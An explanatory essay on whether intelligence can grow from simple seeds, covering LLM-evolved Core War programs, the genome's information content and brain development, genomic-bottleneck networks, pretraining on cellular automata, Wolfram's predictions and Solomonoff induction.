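An arms race can supply new goals without a list of tasks, because every improvement on one side creates a problem for the other. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one memory and each tries to make the others crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the programs and proposed changes to them. Each round searched for a program that could beat all earlier winners.

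The programs that the model wrote at its first attempt beat 1.7% of a collection of human-written programs on average. After 1,000 rounds of changes against a single human-written opponent, a program could beat or tie 27.9% of the collection on average, so the changes had mostly adapted it to that one opponent. Programs evolved against a growing list of opponents became steadily more general, and one of the best matched or beat about 85% of the human-written programs.

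However, the programs' behaviour changed less from round to round, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues estimate that behaviour would need an exponential number of rounds to settle completely, so new behaviour was appearing more slowly but had not stopped. Part of the slowdown came from the design, because each new opponent joined a longer list and so changed the goal less than the one before. When the search considered only the latest opponent, the goal kept changing, but the programs were more likely to form cycles in which one beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first.

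The search also relied on a score that rewarded programs for surviving and eliminating rivals, and on an archive that preserved programs with different styles of play. Performance dropped without the archive. Random changes could replace the language model in principle, but in Core War's language most of them break the program. The model brought knowledge from its training on human writing, and the researchers consider some such prior knowledge crucial for making the search practical.

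## How a small genome grows a brain

Evolution on Earth has produced general intelligence, which none of these systems has done. No step of the process required a full description of a brain. Each human brain grows from a fertilized egg whose genome would fit on a compact disc, and this is the only known case of general intelligence developing from such a small starting point.

### The arithmetic

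DNA is a long chain of paired chemical units called bases. Each pair takes one of four forms, so it stores two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs, or about 6.2 billion bits, which is 775 million bytes. A fertilized egg has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

A human brain has 10¹⁴ or more synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. *Lost in translation* assumes one bit per synapse, which it calls implausibly low, and still gets a total about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. That total leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list of the connections in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take about 260 terabytes. That is about 335,000 times what the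 genome can hold.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million base pairs. That genome could hold about 2,000 copies of a table with one bit for every possible connection between the neurons. The human genome is only about 30 times as long, but the human cortex alone has around ten billion neurons, far too many for such a table to fit.

In his 2002 review of Wolfram's book, Kurzweil estimated that the human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. Both figures are uncertain. The uncompressed genome is about 775 million bytes, so his total requires a 34-fold reduction, and even compression programs designed for DNA save only about a fifth. His total is therefore plausible only if most of the genome does nothing that matters. Much of it probably doesn't, but biologists disagree about how much. Comparisons between mammals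 suggest that selection preserves 5 to 10% of our genome, or roughly 40 to 80 million bytes. The brain's share is even less certain, because most genes are active in the brain and many of them do the same work in every other organ. A reasonable guess is 10 to 100 million bytes, with the full 775 million as the ceiling.

The genome is too small to specify an arbitrary wiring of the brain, but a short program can produce one particular long output, identical every time, as Rule 30 does. The genome's small size alone therefore doesn't show that intelligence must come entirely from learning, as some leading AI researchers conclude according to TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021). Nor does it show that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in different people, as *Lost in translation* concludes. *Constructive connectomics* puts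 the size of a plain table of the mouse brain's connections at about 10 terabytes, but notes that such a table allows for far more arrangements than a growing brain could produce. The table's size therefore overstates the information needed.

### Growth without a blueprint

*Morphogenesis for the Design of Design* (Gershenfeld, 2019) explains that the genome contains a developmental program which, when run, produces a hand with five fingers. The genome does not record the number of fingers anywhere.

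Almost all the cells of an embryo have the same DNA, but they use different genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it and usually builds the protein it describes. Some of these proteins attach to the DNA near other genes and switch them on or off. The proteins in a cell therefore determine which genes it uses next, and those genes supply the next set of proteins. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger compares the genome to a book that is very hard to open at a given page (Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, 2022). Reading one page may take a combination of about 30 proteins that would hardly ever occur together by chance.

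Cells also respond to their neighbours. Some release substances that become more dilute as they spread, so other cells react according to their distance from the source. In the embryo's spinal cord, cells near the source of one such protein become different kinds of neuron from those further away. The new cells then send out their own signals, which set the conditions for the next stage, so some steps can happen only after earlier ones.

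Once neurons have formed, they have to connect. Each grows a long fibre, called an axon, whose tip moves towards some molecules and away from others. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry tested whether experience puts the brain's wiring in order, as most scientists then believed. He cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs, turned their eyes upside down and let the nerves grow back. The fibres returned to their original targets, so the animals saw the world upside down. A frog would lunge downwards at a fly above it and never learned to correct the mistake.

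*Constructive connectomics* suggests how a compact code could direct axons over long distances. When a cell divides, its daughters inherit most of its pattern of active genes, so closely related cells have similar patterns. As the families of cells grow, these similarities form gradients across the brain that axons can follow, so the brain doesn't need a separate map to guide them.

Rules of this kind save the most genomic information when a structure repeats. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of a hundred neurons or of ten billion. But Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules can't encode specialized knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. Some of the genome's information has to specify wiring for particular tasks.

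### Hiesinger's comparison with Rule 110

Hiesinger's book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) alternates between seminars and conversations among four fictional researchers. In one conversation, a geneticist asks how a brain could contain anything that wasn't already in the genes, if the environment contributes nothing. An AI researcher asks whether she can predict what a mutation will do. She says she can for hundreds or thousands of them, but she knows those outcomes because people have already seen them. He replies that a process can give the same result every time and still be unpredictable to anyone who hasn't run it, and gives cellular automata as examples.

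Both characters are partly right. Growth adds no algorithmic complexity beyond what the genome, chance and the environment supply. But it performs a great deal of computation, and nobody can read the result directly from the DNA. Hiesinger uses Rule 110 as his model of this. He told TechTalks that it shows how a system with a "super-simple genome" can produce unlimited complexity, given enough time. He concludes that a brain's information has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy and has no shortcuts.

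Comparing an embryo to a simple cellular automaton is misleading about where the information comes from. Rule 110 performs a particular computation only when its starting row contains the program for it. In an embryo, the laws of chemistry correspond to the rule, since they are the same for a mushroom and a person. The genome corresponds to the starting row, and it is not simple.

Development also tolerates much more variation than Cook's Rule 110 computer, which depends on exact spacing. Two unrelated people differ at several million places in their genomes, yet they nearly always grow brains with the same regions in the same positions. Selection favours embryos that tolerate such differences. A biologist can therefore predict a lot about a human brain without simulating its growth, although a new mutation may still have unexpected effects.

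On this basis, Hiesinger expects narrow AI systems to keep thriving, but says that human intelligence has "currently only one known solution and path", the biological one. He sees no general "human level" for machines to reach, since even a butterfly has an intelligence suited to its own survival. He argues that a machine would need the kind of information that makes human brains human to have human intelligence.

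If the goal is a mind that is human in every detail, this is plausible and nearly true by definition. It is much less convincing for general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains. Even if nobody can predict how an embryo will develop without running the process, a different process might still produce the same abilities. Training a network also takes time and energy, as his argument requires.

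Hiesinger himself told TechTalks that nobody had yet shown a grown network doing something that deep learning cannot. On Brain Inspired, he said that evolving a genome to grow a network for a single task takes far more computation than training the network directly. He also noted that trained networks tend to forget one task when they learn another. Since those interviews, single networks with no growth stage have handled a very wide range of tasks, which weakens the case that growth is necessary.

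### Generating a large network from a small one

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) makes the more testable argument that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome, and that learning builds on them. For example, two closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by the other species still dig like their biological parents. An animal that can function at birth has an advantage over one that needs a month of practice, though learning is valuable when surroundings change quickly. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it may help, because only compact wiring rules can pass through it, and those may also be the most widely useful.

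Zador and three colleagues, in the paper by Shuvaev and colleagues, tested the idea with artificial networks. A small network, standing in for the genome, generates the weights of a large one, standing in for the brain. For recognizing handwritten digits, the procedure was:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Label each of its neurons with ten binary digits. Train the small network to take the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.
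3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's outputs.
4. Train the large network briefly again, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The researchers then tested the large network, which had 636,010 weights and similar settings, with the generated weights before any further training. The version with 322-fold compression used separate small networks for different parts of the large one. Together, the small networks had 1,973 numbers.

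| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their typical sizes.

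The compression figures are less impressive than they look, because the large network had far more weights than the task needs. A network with no middle layer has 7,850 parameters and recognizes about 92% of the digits after ordinary training. Compared with that network, the compression is about fourfold.

In the video game BeamRider, the large network played nearly as well as a trained one at compressions of up to about 3,500-fold. The main result for a simulated running cheetah used only 4.9-fold compression, though performance declined modestly beyond that. Training without compression often produced cheetahs that earned high scores by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those trained with compression ran normally. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, both kinds did badly at first, but those trained with compression recovered faster.

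The generated networks mainly gained a head start. In the photograph task, they improved with further training along the same curve as a network that started at random, but from a higher starting point. The head start did not always carry over to a new task. A network generated for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. The network generated for photographs helped with reading house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights would have, and it required 92 times fewer values.

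These experiments show that compact descriptions of working networks exist, but not that evolution would find them. The small network learned from a large one that had already trained on the task, as if parents passed on what they had learned through their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this is biologically unrealistic. Their highest compression is also only about a hundredth of what the human cortex seems to require, although they argue that their method could compress larger networks much further.

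### Later tests

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the small network produces a range of likely values for each weight instead of one value. This is closer to biology, because chance affects how real neurons connect.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large network that reads a stream of binary digits and reports whether the last *n* contain an odd number of 1s, for every *n* up to a limit. The network consists of copies of one module, with a new copy for each *n*. Linking two modules of 80 neurons takes 6,400 weights, so training the links directly requires much more computation as modules are added. Instead, a small network generated all the links, and its size hardly changed as the large network grew. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, networks with generated links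 also withstood random damage to those links better than directly trained networks did.

The task suits this method unusually well because each added module has to do almost the same thing as the last, and the generated links were similar from module to module. The method also worked on a second memory task, but the team again trained the small network by gradient descent. Some small networks made no progress for a while, depending on their random starting weights.

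Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew small networks from a single cell on a grid. A genome of 54 numbers sets how the cells release chemical signals, divide, turn into neurons and extend axons. The researchers drew 50,000 genomes at random and tested how long each resulting network could balance a pole on a moving cart, up to a limit of 500 steps. About 95% averaged fewer than 200 steps, while 769 averaged at least 475.

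The team then let the connections change with activity, a simple form of learning. This helped reasonably good networks much more than bad ones. With the best settings for each network, those that had averaged between 350 and 450 steps gained about 61 steps, while those that had averaged below 200 gained only about two.

This supports Zador's view that learning depends on what growth supplies. It is weaker evidence that good seeds are hard to find, because one random genome in 65 was good enough for this task. It also doesn't show much compression, because in the network the paper illustrates, 54 numbers grew just seven neurons and 13 connections. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a 2023 paper on wiring rules, notes that nobody has reproduced evolution's discoveries as a systematic way of finding powerful networks.

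### How simple the seed is

The rule table of an elementary cellular automaton takes up one byte. The raw human genome is 775 million times that size, and the information for the brain alone is 11.5 million times that size by Kurzweil's low estimate. The growth of a brain shows that a mind can come from something much smaller than itself, but it does not show that a mind can come from something as small as Rule 110.

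The contents of the genome also matter more than its length. A random string of 775 million bytes would almost certainly grow nothing. The human genome is the result of more than three billion years of selection on countless organisms. Anyone who wants to start from an equally short program has to find it first, and its length does not indicate how long the search will take.

DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it. *An instruction language for self-construction in the context of neural networks* describes biological construction as an interplay between cells and the genome that encodes what they do. In 2010, researchers at Craig Venter's institute put a synthetic bacterial genome into a cell of a related species, and the cell's descendants had the traits encoded by the new genome. This suggests that DNA supplies most of what distinguishes one organism from another, but the experiment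 still needed a working cell. A full account of the seed would therefore have to include the cell's machinery. The genome encodes most of that machinery, so including it may add little information, but no one has measured how much.

The adult mind also draws on years of experience. Zador calls humans an outlier because we spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal. By a common estimate, each eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, which in ten minutes adds up to as many bits as the whole genome contains. Most of this input is repetitive and soon forgotten, but a child keeps a language and much else that earlier generations took thousands of years to work out. The genome grows a brain that can learn these things, but the child needs other people to learn them from.

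A simpler seed may still be possible. The human genome puts an upper limit on how long the inherited part of the seed has to be, given a cell and a suitable upbringing, but it sets no lower limit. There was little evolutionary pressure to keep the genome short, and an onion's is about five times as long as ours. Unlike an engineer's design, our genome also has to build a liver and an immune system, and every change in its evolution had to leave an organism that could survive.

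Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and he thinks much of our intelligence comes from enlarging and elaborating a cortex that early mammals already had. If so, the instructions responsible for human intelligence and the ability to learn may take up only a small fraction of the genome, but nobody has yet identified them.

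## Training language models on the output of simple programs

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers have asked whether a network could get part of its ability from the output of simple programs instead. Such data is easy to generate in unlimited amounts and contains no human thought. If training on it improved a network at unrelated tasks, that would suggest that networks can learn something general from complex behaviour, whatever its source.

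These experiments use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Its attention layers let it use information from any earlier item, and its other main layers, called MLPs, process each position separately. The weights start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them.

### One network for each rule

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate networks, modelled on the language model GPT-2, to predict different elementary cellular automata. They ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from random starting rows and cut out windows 100 cells wide and 60 steps long. Each network received the rows in order and had to predict the next row or, in other runs, the row five steps ahead. Every round of training used fresh data, so memorizing particular patterns would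 not have helped.

The researchers scored each rule's output mainly by its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces in a sequence and is low for stripes and highest for coin tosses. They also used file compression, two measures of how quickly information or a small disturbance spreads, and Wolfram's four classes.

To test what each network had gained, they froze its inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on four tasks:

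- Easy reasoning: coloured squares on a grid change colour in a fixed order, and the network predicts what comes next.
- Hard reasoning: shapes of four kinds change colour, turn and move, all at once.
- Chess: the network predicts the next move in games between strong human players.
- Nim: the network predicts the best move in a game in which players take objects from heaps.

Nearly all the networks eventually solved the reasoning tasks, so the researchers compared how fast they learned. The score was one divided by the number of training rounds needed to reach 80% accuracy. For Nim they lowered the threshold to 20%, because most networks never got beyond that. For chess they used final accuracy.

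| Task | Correlation with the rule's complexity | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | 0.73 | 54% |
| Nim | 0.63 | 40% |
| Chess | 0.44 | 19% |
| Hard reasoning | 0.39 | 15% |

All four correlations are statistically significant, but this score explains less than half of the variation between networks on chess and hard reasoning. The published p-value for chess implies a sample of only about 34 rules, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

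Networks trained on uniform and periodic rules (classes 1 and 2) learned the reasoning tasks more slowly on average than those trained on classes 3 and 4, and networks trained on class 4 rules did best at chess. Networks trained on some class 3 rules, notably Rules 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on chess and hard reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, and that the output of very chaotic rules is too much like noise for networks to learn anything from it. They cite Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield's 1993 experiment as earlier support, although that experiment did not find that useful rules cluster at the edge of chaos.

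The evidence for a sweet spot comes from the poor results of a few networks trained on chaotic rules, since the correlations rise steadily and don't show a peak. Those networks may have done badly because they were slow to learn their rules, not because the output was too much like noise to be useful for training. Rule 150 makes a cell black when an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are black, and Rule 105 does the opposite. A program can predict their next row as easily as Rule 110's. But gradient descent often has trouble with odd-or-even rules, because knowing only one or two of the cells gives no clue to the answer. Rule 146 may be hard to learn for the same reason, since it differs from Rule 150 in just one entry of its table.

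### Whether exposure to complexity is enough

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". Part of their evidence is that networks trained on more complex rules paid more attention to the previous ten rows (a correlation of 0.66), even though a network could make its predictions by learning the eight-bit rule and looking only at the current row. The researchers suggest that these networks had found more elaborate solutions, which they could reuse on other tasks. Networks trained on the rows in shuffled order learned the easy reasoning task much more slowly, so the intricacy of individual rows was not enough.

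But using earlier rows isn't necessarily a sign of intelligence, since they add almost nothing to what the current row already determines. It may only mean that the network found a roundabout solution.

The experiments also leave the conjecture largely untested. The researchers compared networks with 67,000, 85 million and 708 million weights, and the larger ones learned Rule 110 from less data. But the comparison measured only how well they predicted the automaton, so it doesn't show whether larger networks gain more general ability. Each network also learned a single rule, so it never had to work out which rule applied. The tests were narrow too, since both reasoning tasks involve patterns that change step by step on a grid, much like an automaton, and no test involved language.

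Every test also required further training on examples of the task, such as chess games that people had played. Exposure to complexity can't be enough on its own, since a camera pointed at a screen running Rule 110 receives the same complexity and learns nothing. The conjecture depends on a learner that already has millions of adjustable weights and a good method of adjusting them.

### A new rule for every sequence

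Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a different rule for every sequence. They generated the data as follows:

1. Set the weights of a small neural network at random. This network is the update rule of a neural cellular automaton, and nobody trains it.
2. Fill a 12 × 12 grid with random cells in ten colours, and treat opposite edges as joined.
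3. Apply the rule repeatedly and record each grid.
4. Compress the record with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Discard it unless the compressed file is more than half the original size, which removes the simplest patterns.
5. Cut each grid into blocks of 2 × 2 cells. Each of the 10,000 possible blocks becomes a token, the unit that a language model processes. In ordinary text, a token is a word or part of one.

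A transformer then learned to predict the next token. Each sequence used a new rule, so the model could do well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids and applying it to the later ones.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a transformer with 1.6 billion weights on 164 million automaton tokens, then on ordinary text in the usual way. For web pages, this second stage used nine billion tokens, so the automaton data made up less than 2% of the total. They kept all the weights from the first stage except those tied to particular tokens, since a block of coloured cells has no equivalent in English.

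They measured the results by perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model's predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 14 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. The table compares a first stage of training on automata with first stages on strings of matching brackets and on ordinary web text, each using the same number of tokens.

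| Main training text | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Computer code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

A first stage of training on automata lowered perplexity by 4 to 6%. A model with three billion weights, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, also improved by about 6%, and it reached the ordinary model's final score 1.6 times as fast. Using 164 million automaton tokens in the first stage gave a result about 5% better than using 1.6 billion tokens of text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network at the start of its training picks up mostly shallow, local patterns from text, whereas it has to infer a rule from each automaton sequence. They also note that text is repetitive.

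The gains in reasoning were smaller. On school mathematics problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. One programming test showed no significant gain, but another improved by several points. On a varied set of reasoning questions, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, while the score for a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. The automaton stage seems to have made the answers to these questions more varied without making them more reliable.

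The best level of automaton complexity depended on the text. The most useful automaton records compressed to more than half their original size for web pages, and to 30–40% for computer code. The texts themselves follow the same order, with web pages and mathematics compressing to 60–70% of their size and code to 32%. Lee and colleagues propose matching the complexity of the automata to that of the text, which is plausible but based on only a few kinds of text. Their other results complicate the idea that more complexity is better for web pages. As the amount of automaton data grew, automata with 10 or 15 colours stopped bringing further gains, while two-colour automata, which produce simpler patterns, continued to help.

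### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

When Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers to random weights after the first stage, they lost more of the benefit than when they reset any other part. For web pages, resetting the MLPs helped. The researchers also looked for induction heads, parts of the attention layers that continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence, an induction head attends to B when A comes up again. The test was designed so that only about 1% of heads in untrained networks would pass. In the automaton-trained networks, 22 times as many passed, or roughly a fifth of the heads. But training on text also produces induction heads, and the researchers compared the automaton-trained networks only with untrained ones.

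Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already studied this question in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, using tiny two-layer transformers. They trained each network first on one simple kind of data and then on a test task. In the recall task, the network receives 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them. In the reversed addition task, the digits run from right to left, which makes carrying easier.

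| First stage | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Nested brackets, four kinds | 98.3% | 52.7% | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Rule 110 | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Removing duplicates, attention layers only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| The same attention layers with MLPs from Rule 110 | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

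No single kind of data improved all four tasks. Brackets made recall nearly perfect but more than halved accuracy on reversed addition. Rule 110 helped with addition but not with recall or sorting, and its apparent gain on reversed addition could be due to chance, because accuracy varied widely between runs. The combined network in the last row did well on all four tasks, but only because the researchers knew which parts to take from which network.

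Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed most of the benefit for recall and addition. Some of the benefit survived for sorting and for predicting words in simple stories, which suggests that the first stage of training had helped partly by giving the weights better sizes.

It is still unclear which layers matter for language. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on simple exercises such as sorting a list or merging two lists without duplicates. After just 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a model needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same error on it. Keeping only the MLPs from this first stage worked even better for web text, while keeping only the attention layers worked best for code without comments. The MLP result conflicts with what Lee and colleagues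 found for web text, though differences in the data or the networks might explain this.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated the automaton experiment with its original settings and found that the automaton stage improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then started the weights that represent tokens at much smaller random values. This improved the models with and without the automaton stage, but it helped the model without it more, which closed the gap.

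Lee and colleagues tested whether better starting weights could explain their result. In one test, they gave a network random weights with the same basic statistics as those of an automaton-trained network. In another, they used a known method for setting the starting weights of attention layers. Neither recovered more than a small part of the gain, but they seem not to have tried the setting that later closed the gap.

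The comparison with text may also have been unfair. In earlier studies, including the automaton experiment, researchers treated text in the first stage as a separate run and reset the optimizer before the main training. The optimizer keeps running averages to decide how far to adjust each weight. Stern and colleagues found that resetting it made the final results worse for text, which may partly explain why extra text seemed to help so little.

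They also asked whether a first stage is worth the computing it uses. With a fixed amount of computing, using part of it on automata or brackets never gave better predictions of text than using all of it on text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to reuse them many times. A first stage did help when it was added to the normal training and there was very little text, 50 or 100 million tokens. By a billion tokens, the advantage was gone.

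Their largest model had 881 million weights, whereas Lee and colleagues had also found gains at 1.6 and three billion. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to seven billion weights in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* and found that the benefits lasted. They mostly used brackets for the first stage of training, with automata as one of several alternatives. Across three model sizes and four mixtures of text, the average score on ten tests rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. An equally long first stage of ordinary text made little difference. At three billion weights, the bracket stage saved at least 21 billion tokens of text.

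The two teams' results are hard to reconcile. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured test scores and did not claim better predictions of text, but Stern and colleagues also measured test scores and found no consistent advantage. The larger study did not vary the starting weights, so its gains might also shrink against a better-tuned ordinary model. For automata in particular, the reported improvement in predicting text now looks much less secure than when it first appeared in March 2026.

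### Habits and knowledge

If the first stage teaches a model anything lasting, the most likely lesson is how to use information from earlier in a text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that test scores rose only for kinds of data that made a model better at retrieving something from much earlier, such as a list of nouns. Better grammar did not explain the gains. This fits the results on induction heads and recall, and also explains why training on brackets can help, since closing a bracket correctly requires keeping track of which ones are open.

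Networks trained on automata with changing rules should also learn to infer a rule from examples. However, Stern and colleagues found that networks lost what they had learned about automata and brackets once training on text began. Mixing the same data into the text throughout training preserved those skills but did not significantly improve the networks' predictions of text.

The language models here could learn facts about the world only from the ordinary text in their later training. A model trained only on coloured grids has no representation of any English word, and it can't learn from the grids that Paris is in France or that glass breaks. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the benefit of a bracket stage collapsed when they removed web text from the main training, though increasing the mathematical text thirteenfold did not change the benefit. Even the general habits may therefore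 be useful only with the right human data to apply them to.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can generate all their procedural data, and suggest that a formula might someday set a network's starting weights without training on such data. If so, training on millions of examples would only be an inefficient way to find a good starting point for learning.

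## Whether a short learning program can become a general mind

A network cannot learn without data, however good its starting weights are. Wolfram made a similar point in 2002. He predicted that the core of human-like thinking would need only simple rules, but thought that a recognizably human-like system would also need a great deal of human experience.

### What Wolfram predicted

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram expresses a "strong suspicion" that rather simple rules can carry out most of the core processes of general human-like thinking. He adds that these processes would probably not be enough, because a system would almost certainly need "a human-like base of experience" to relate to people in a meaningful way. He suggests that large-scale recordings of human experience might supply part of this base, but that the system might well have to interact with the world much as a person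 does, and so might need parts that imitate many details of human biology.

Wolfram also suspects that the simple core is memory, and that it underlies almost every major aspect of thinking. He suspects that generalization, analogy and intuition all depend on retrieving memories by their similarity to the present case. He doubts that logic is fundamental, and suggests that when people reason step by step, they are mostly recalling patterns of argument they learned earlier.

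In a 1998 interview, David Stork asked whether systems as simple as cellular automata could help with hard problems in AI, such as working out what a picture shows. Wolfram said "Definitely", and that he expected general-purpose mechanisms, built up from simple systems "that work a bit like cellular automata", to solve such problems without elaborate special-purpose engineering. His position sounds bolder there than in the book because his answer did not mention experience. He also said that nobody would believe him until someone had done it. In the book, he likewise writes that only working systems would provide really convincing evidence, and he describes the programs of the time as "almost farcically inadequate" at everyday thinking.

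### How language models compare

Language models now provide evidence of the kind he wanted, because the method behind them fits in a few pages of code. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching version of a small language model, defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. It relies on large software libraries for routine mathematics, and companies need much more code to spread the work over thousands of chips.

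The weights that a short learning program produces and the data it learns from are far larger than the program itself. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights, and the company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

| Part | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Code for a basic language model | 600 lines, or 30,000 bytes |
| Kimi K2's training text | 15.5 trillion tokens, or 60 trillion bytes |
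| Kimi K2's weights | a trillion numbers, or a trillion bytes |

The text is about two billion times as long as the code, so Wolfram was right that a base of human experience would be crucial. In his note on the future of machine thinking, which has held up especially well, he wrote that even speech recognition and translation seem to need human-like amounts of background knowledge. He was also right that general-purpose mechanisms would replace much special-purpose engineering, since the same kind of network now translates, writes programs and describes pictures. Even his guess about memory has a rough counterpart in the attention layer, which compares the current token with earlier ones and draws most heavily on those that match best.

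Other parts of the prediction were less accurate. Language models trained on recorded text got much further than he thought likely for a system that had never lived in the world like a person. He suspected that ordinary computers, which do one thing at a time, would be fast enough, but companies train these models on huge numbers of chips working in parallel. The networks' design also takes little from cellular automata, since attention connects distant positions directly.

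Wolfram's main claim, that the core processes need only simple rules, is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as the core. The code that runs a trained model is as short as the code that trains it. If that code is the core and the weights are stored experience, Wolfram was right. But the weights also contain procedures, such as the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern, and perhaps many others that nobody has identified. If thinking consists of those procedures, its rules may be long, and the short training program only found them. To settle the question, researchers would have to separate a model's skills from its knowledge and measure how much space the skills take up.

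### Solomonoff induction

A short training program works because the model learns nearly everything from the data. In theory, a short definition can describe a much better learner than any language model, if computing time is unlimited.

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published such a definition in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains it as a method of predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. In outline, it works like this:

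1. Consider every possible program, and give a program of *k* bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Discard every program whose output contradicts the bits seen so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 0 next, and of those that print a 1, and use the two totals as odds.

Suppose only two programs still fit the data. One is 20 bits long and prints a 1 next, and the other is 25 bits long and prints a 0. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the method puts the probability of a 1 at 32/33, or about 97%.

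Suppose a predictor receives one penalty point whenever it gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2, two points for 1/4, three for 1/8, and so on. On a sequence of any length, Solomonoff's method receives at most about *k* more points than any rival that a *k*-bit program can run. This is because its probability for the whole sequence is a sum that includes the rival's probability multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ. The sum can't be smaller than that term, and a factor of 2⁻ᵏ adds *k* points. Learning a pattern that takes 10,000 bits to describe therefore adds at most about 10,000 points, even over a trillion predictions.

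But no computer can run the method. Some programs fit the data so far and then compute forever without printing another bit, and by Turing's theorem no general procedure can recognize them all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more basic obstacle in 1963. For any computable predictor, another program can always print the bit that the predictor rates as less likely, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

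Sterkenburg considers whether Solomonoff's method can still serve as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. One can limit the programs' length and running time, and the predictions approach Solomonoff's as the limits rise. However, every limited version loses the guarantee of eventually learning any computable pattern, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. The weights also depend on the programming language, and the theory does not single one out. Sterkenburg points out that any working method counts as an approximation under some choice of language and limits. Engineers therefore get almost no guidance from the advice to approximate the ideal, and Sterkenburg recommends thinking hard about which assumptions a learner should start with.

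Some researchers hope that the theory explains why neural networks learn so well. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who gave small networks random weights and looked at which functions of a few bits they computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a file-compression method, came up far more often than complicated ones. So even an untrained network favours simple functions, somewhat as Solomonoff's method does. Sterkenburg accepts that this may be significant, but he objects to treating one compression method as a measure of simplicity in general. The finding identifies one assumption built into a network, but researchers still have to find out which kinds of data that assumption suits.

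### AIXI

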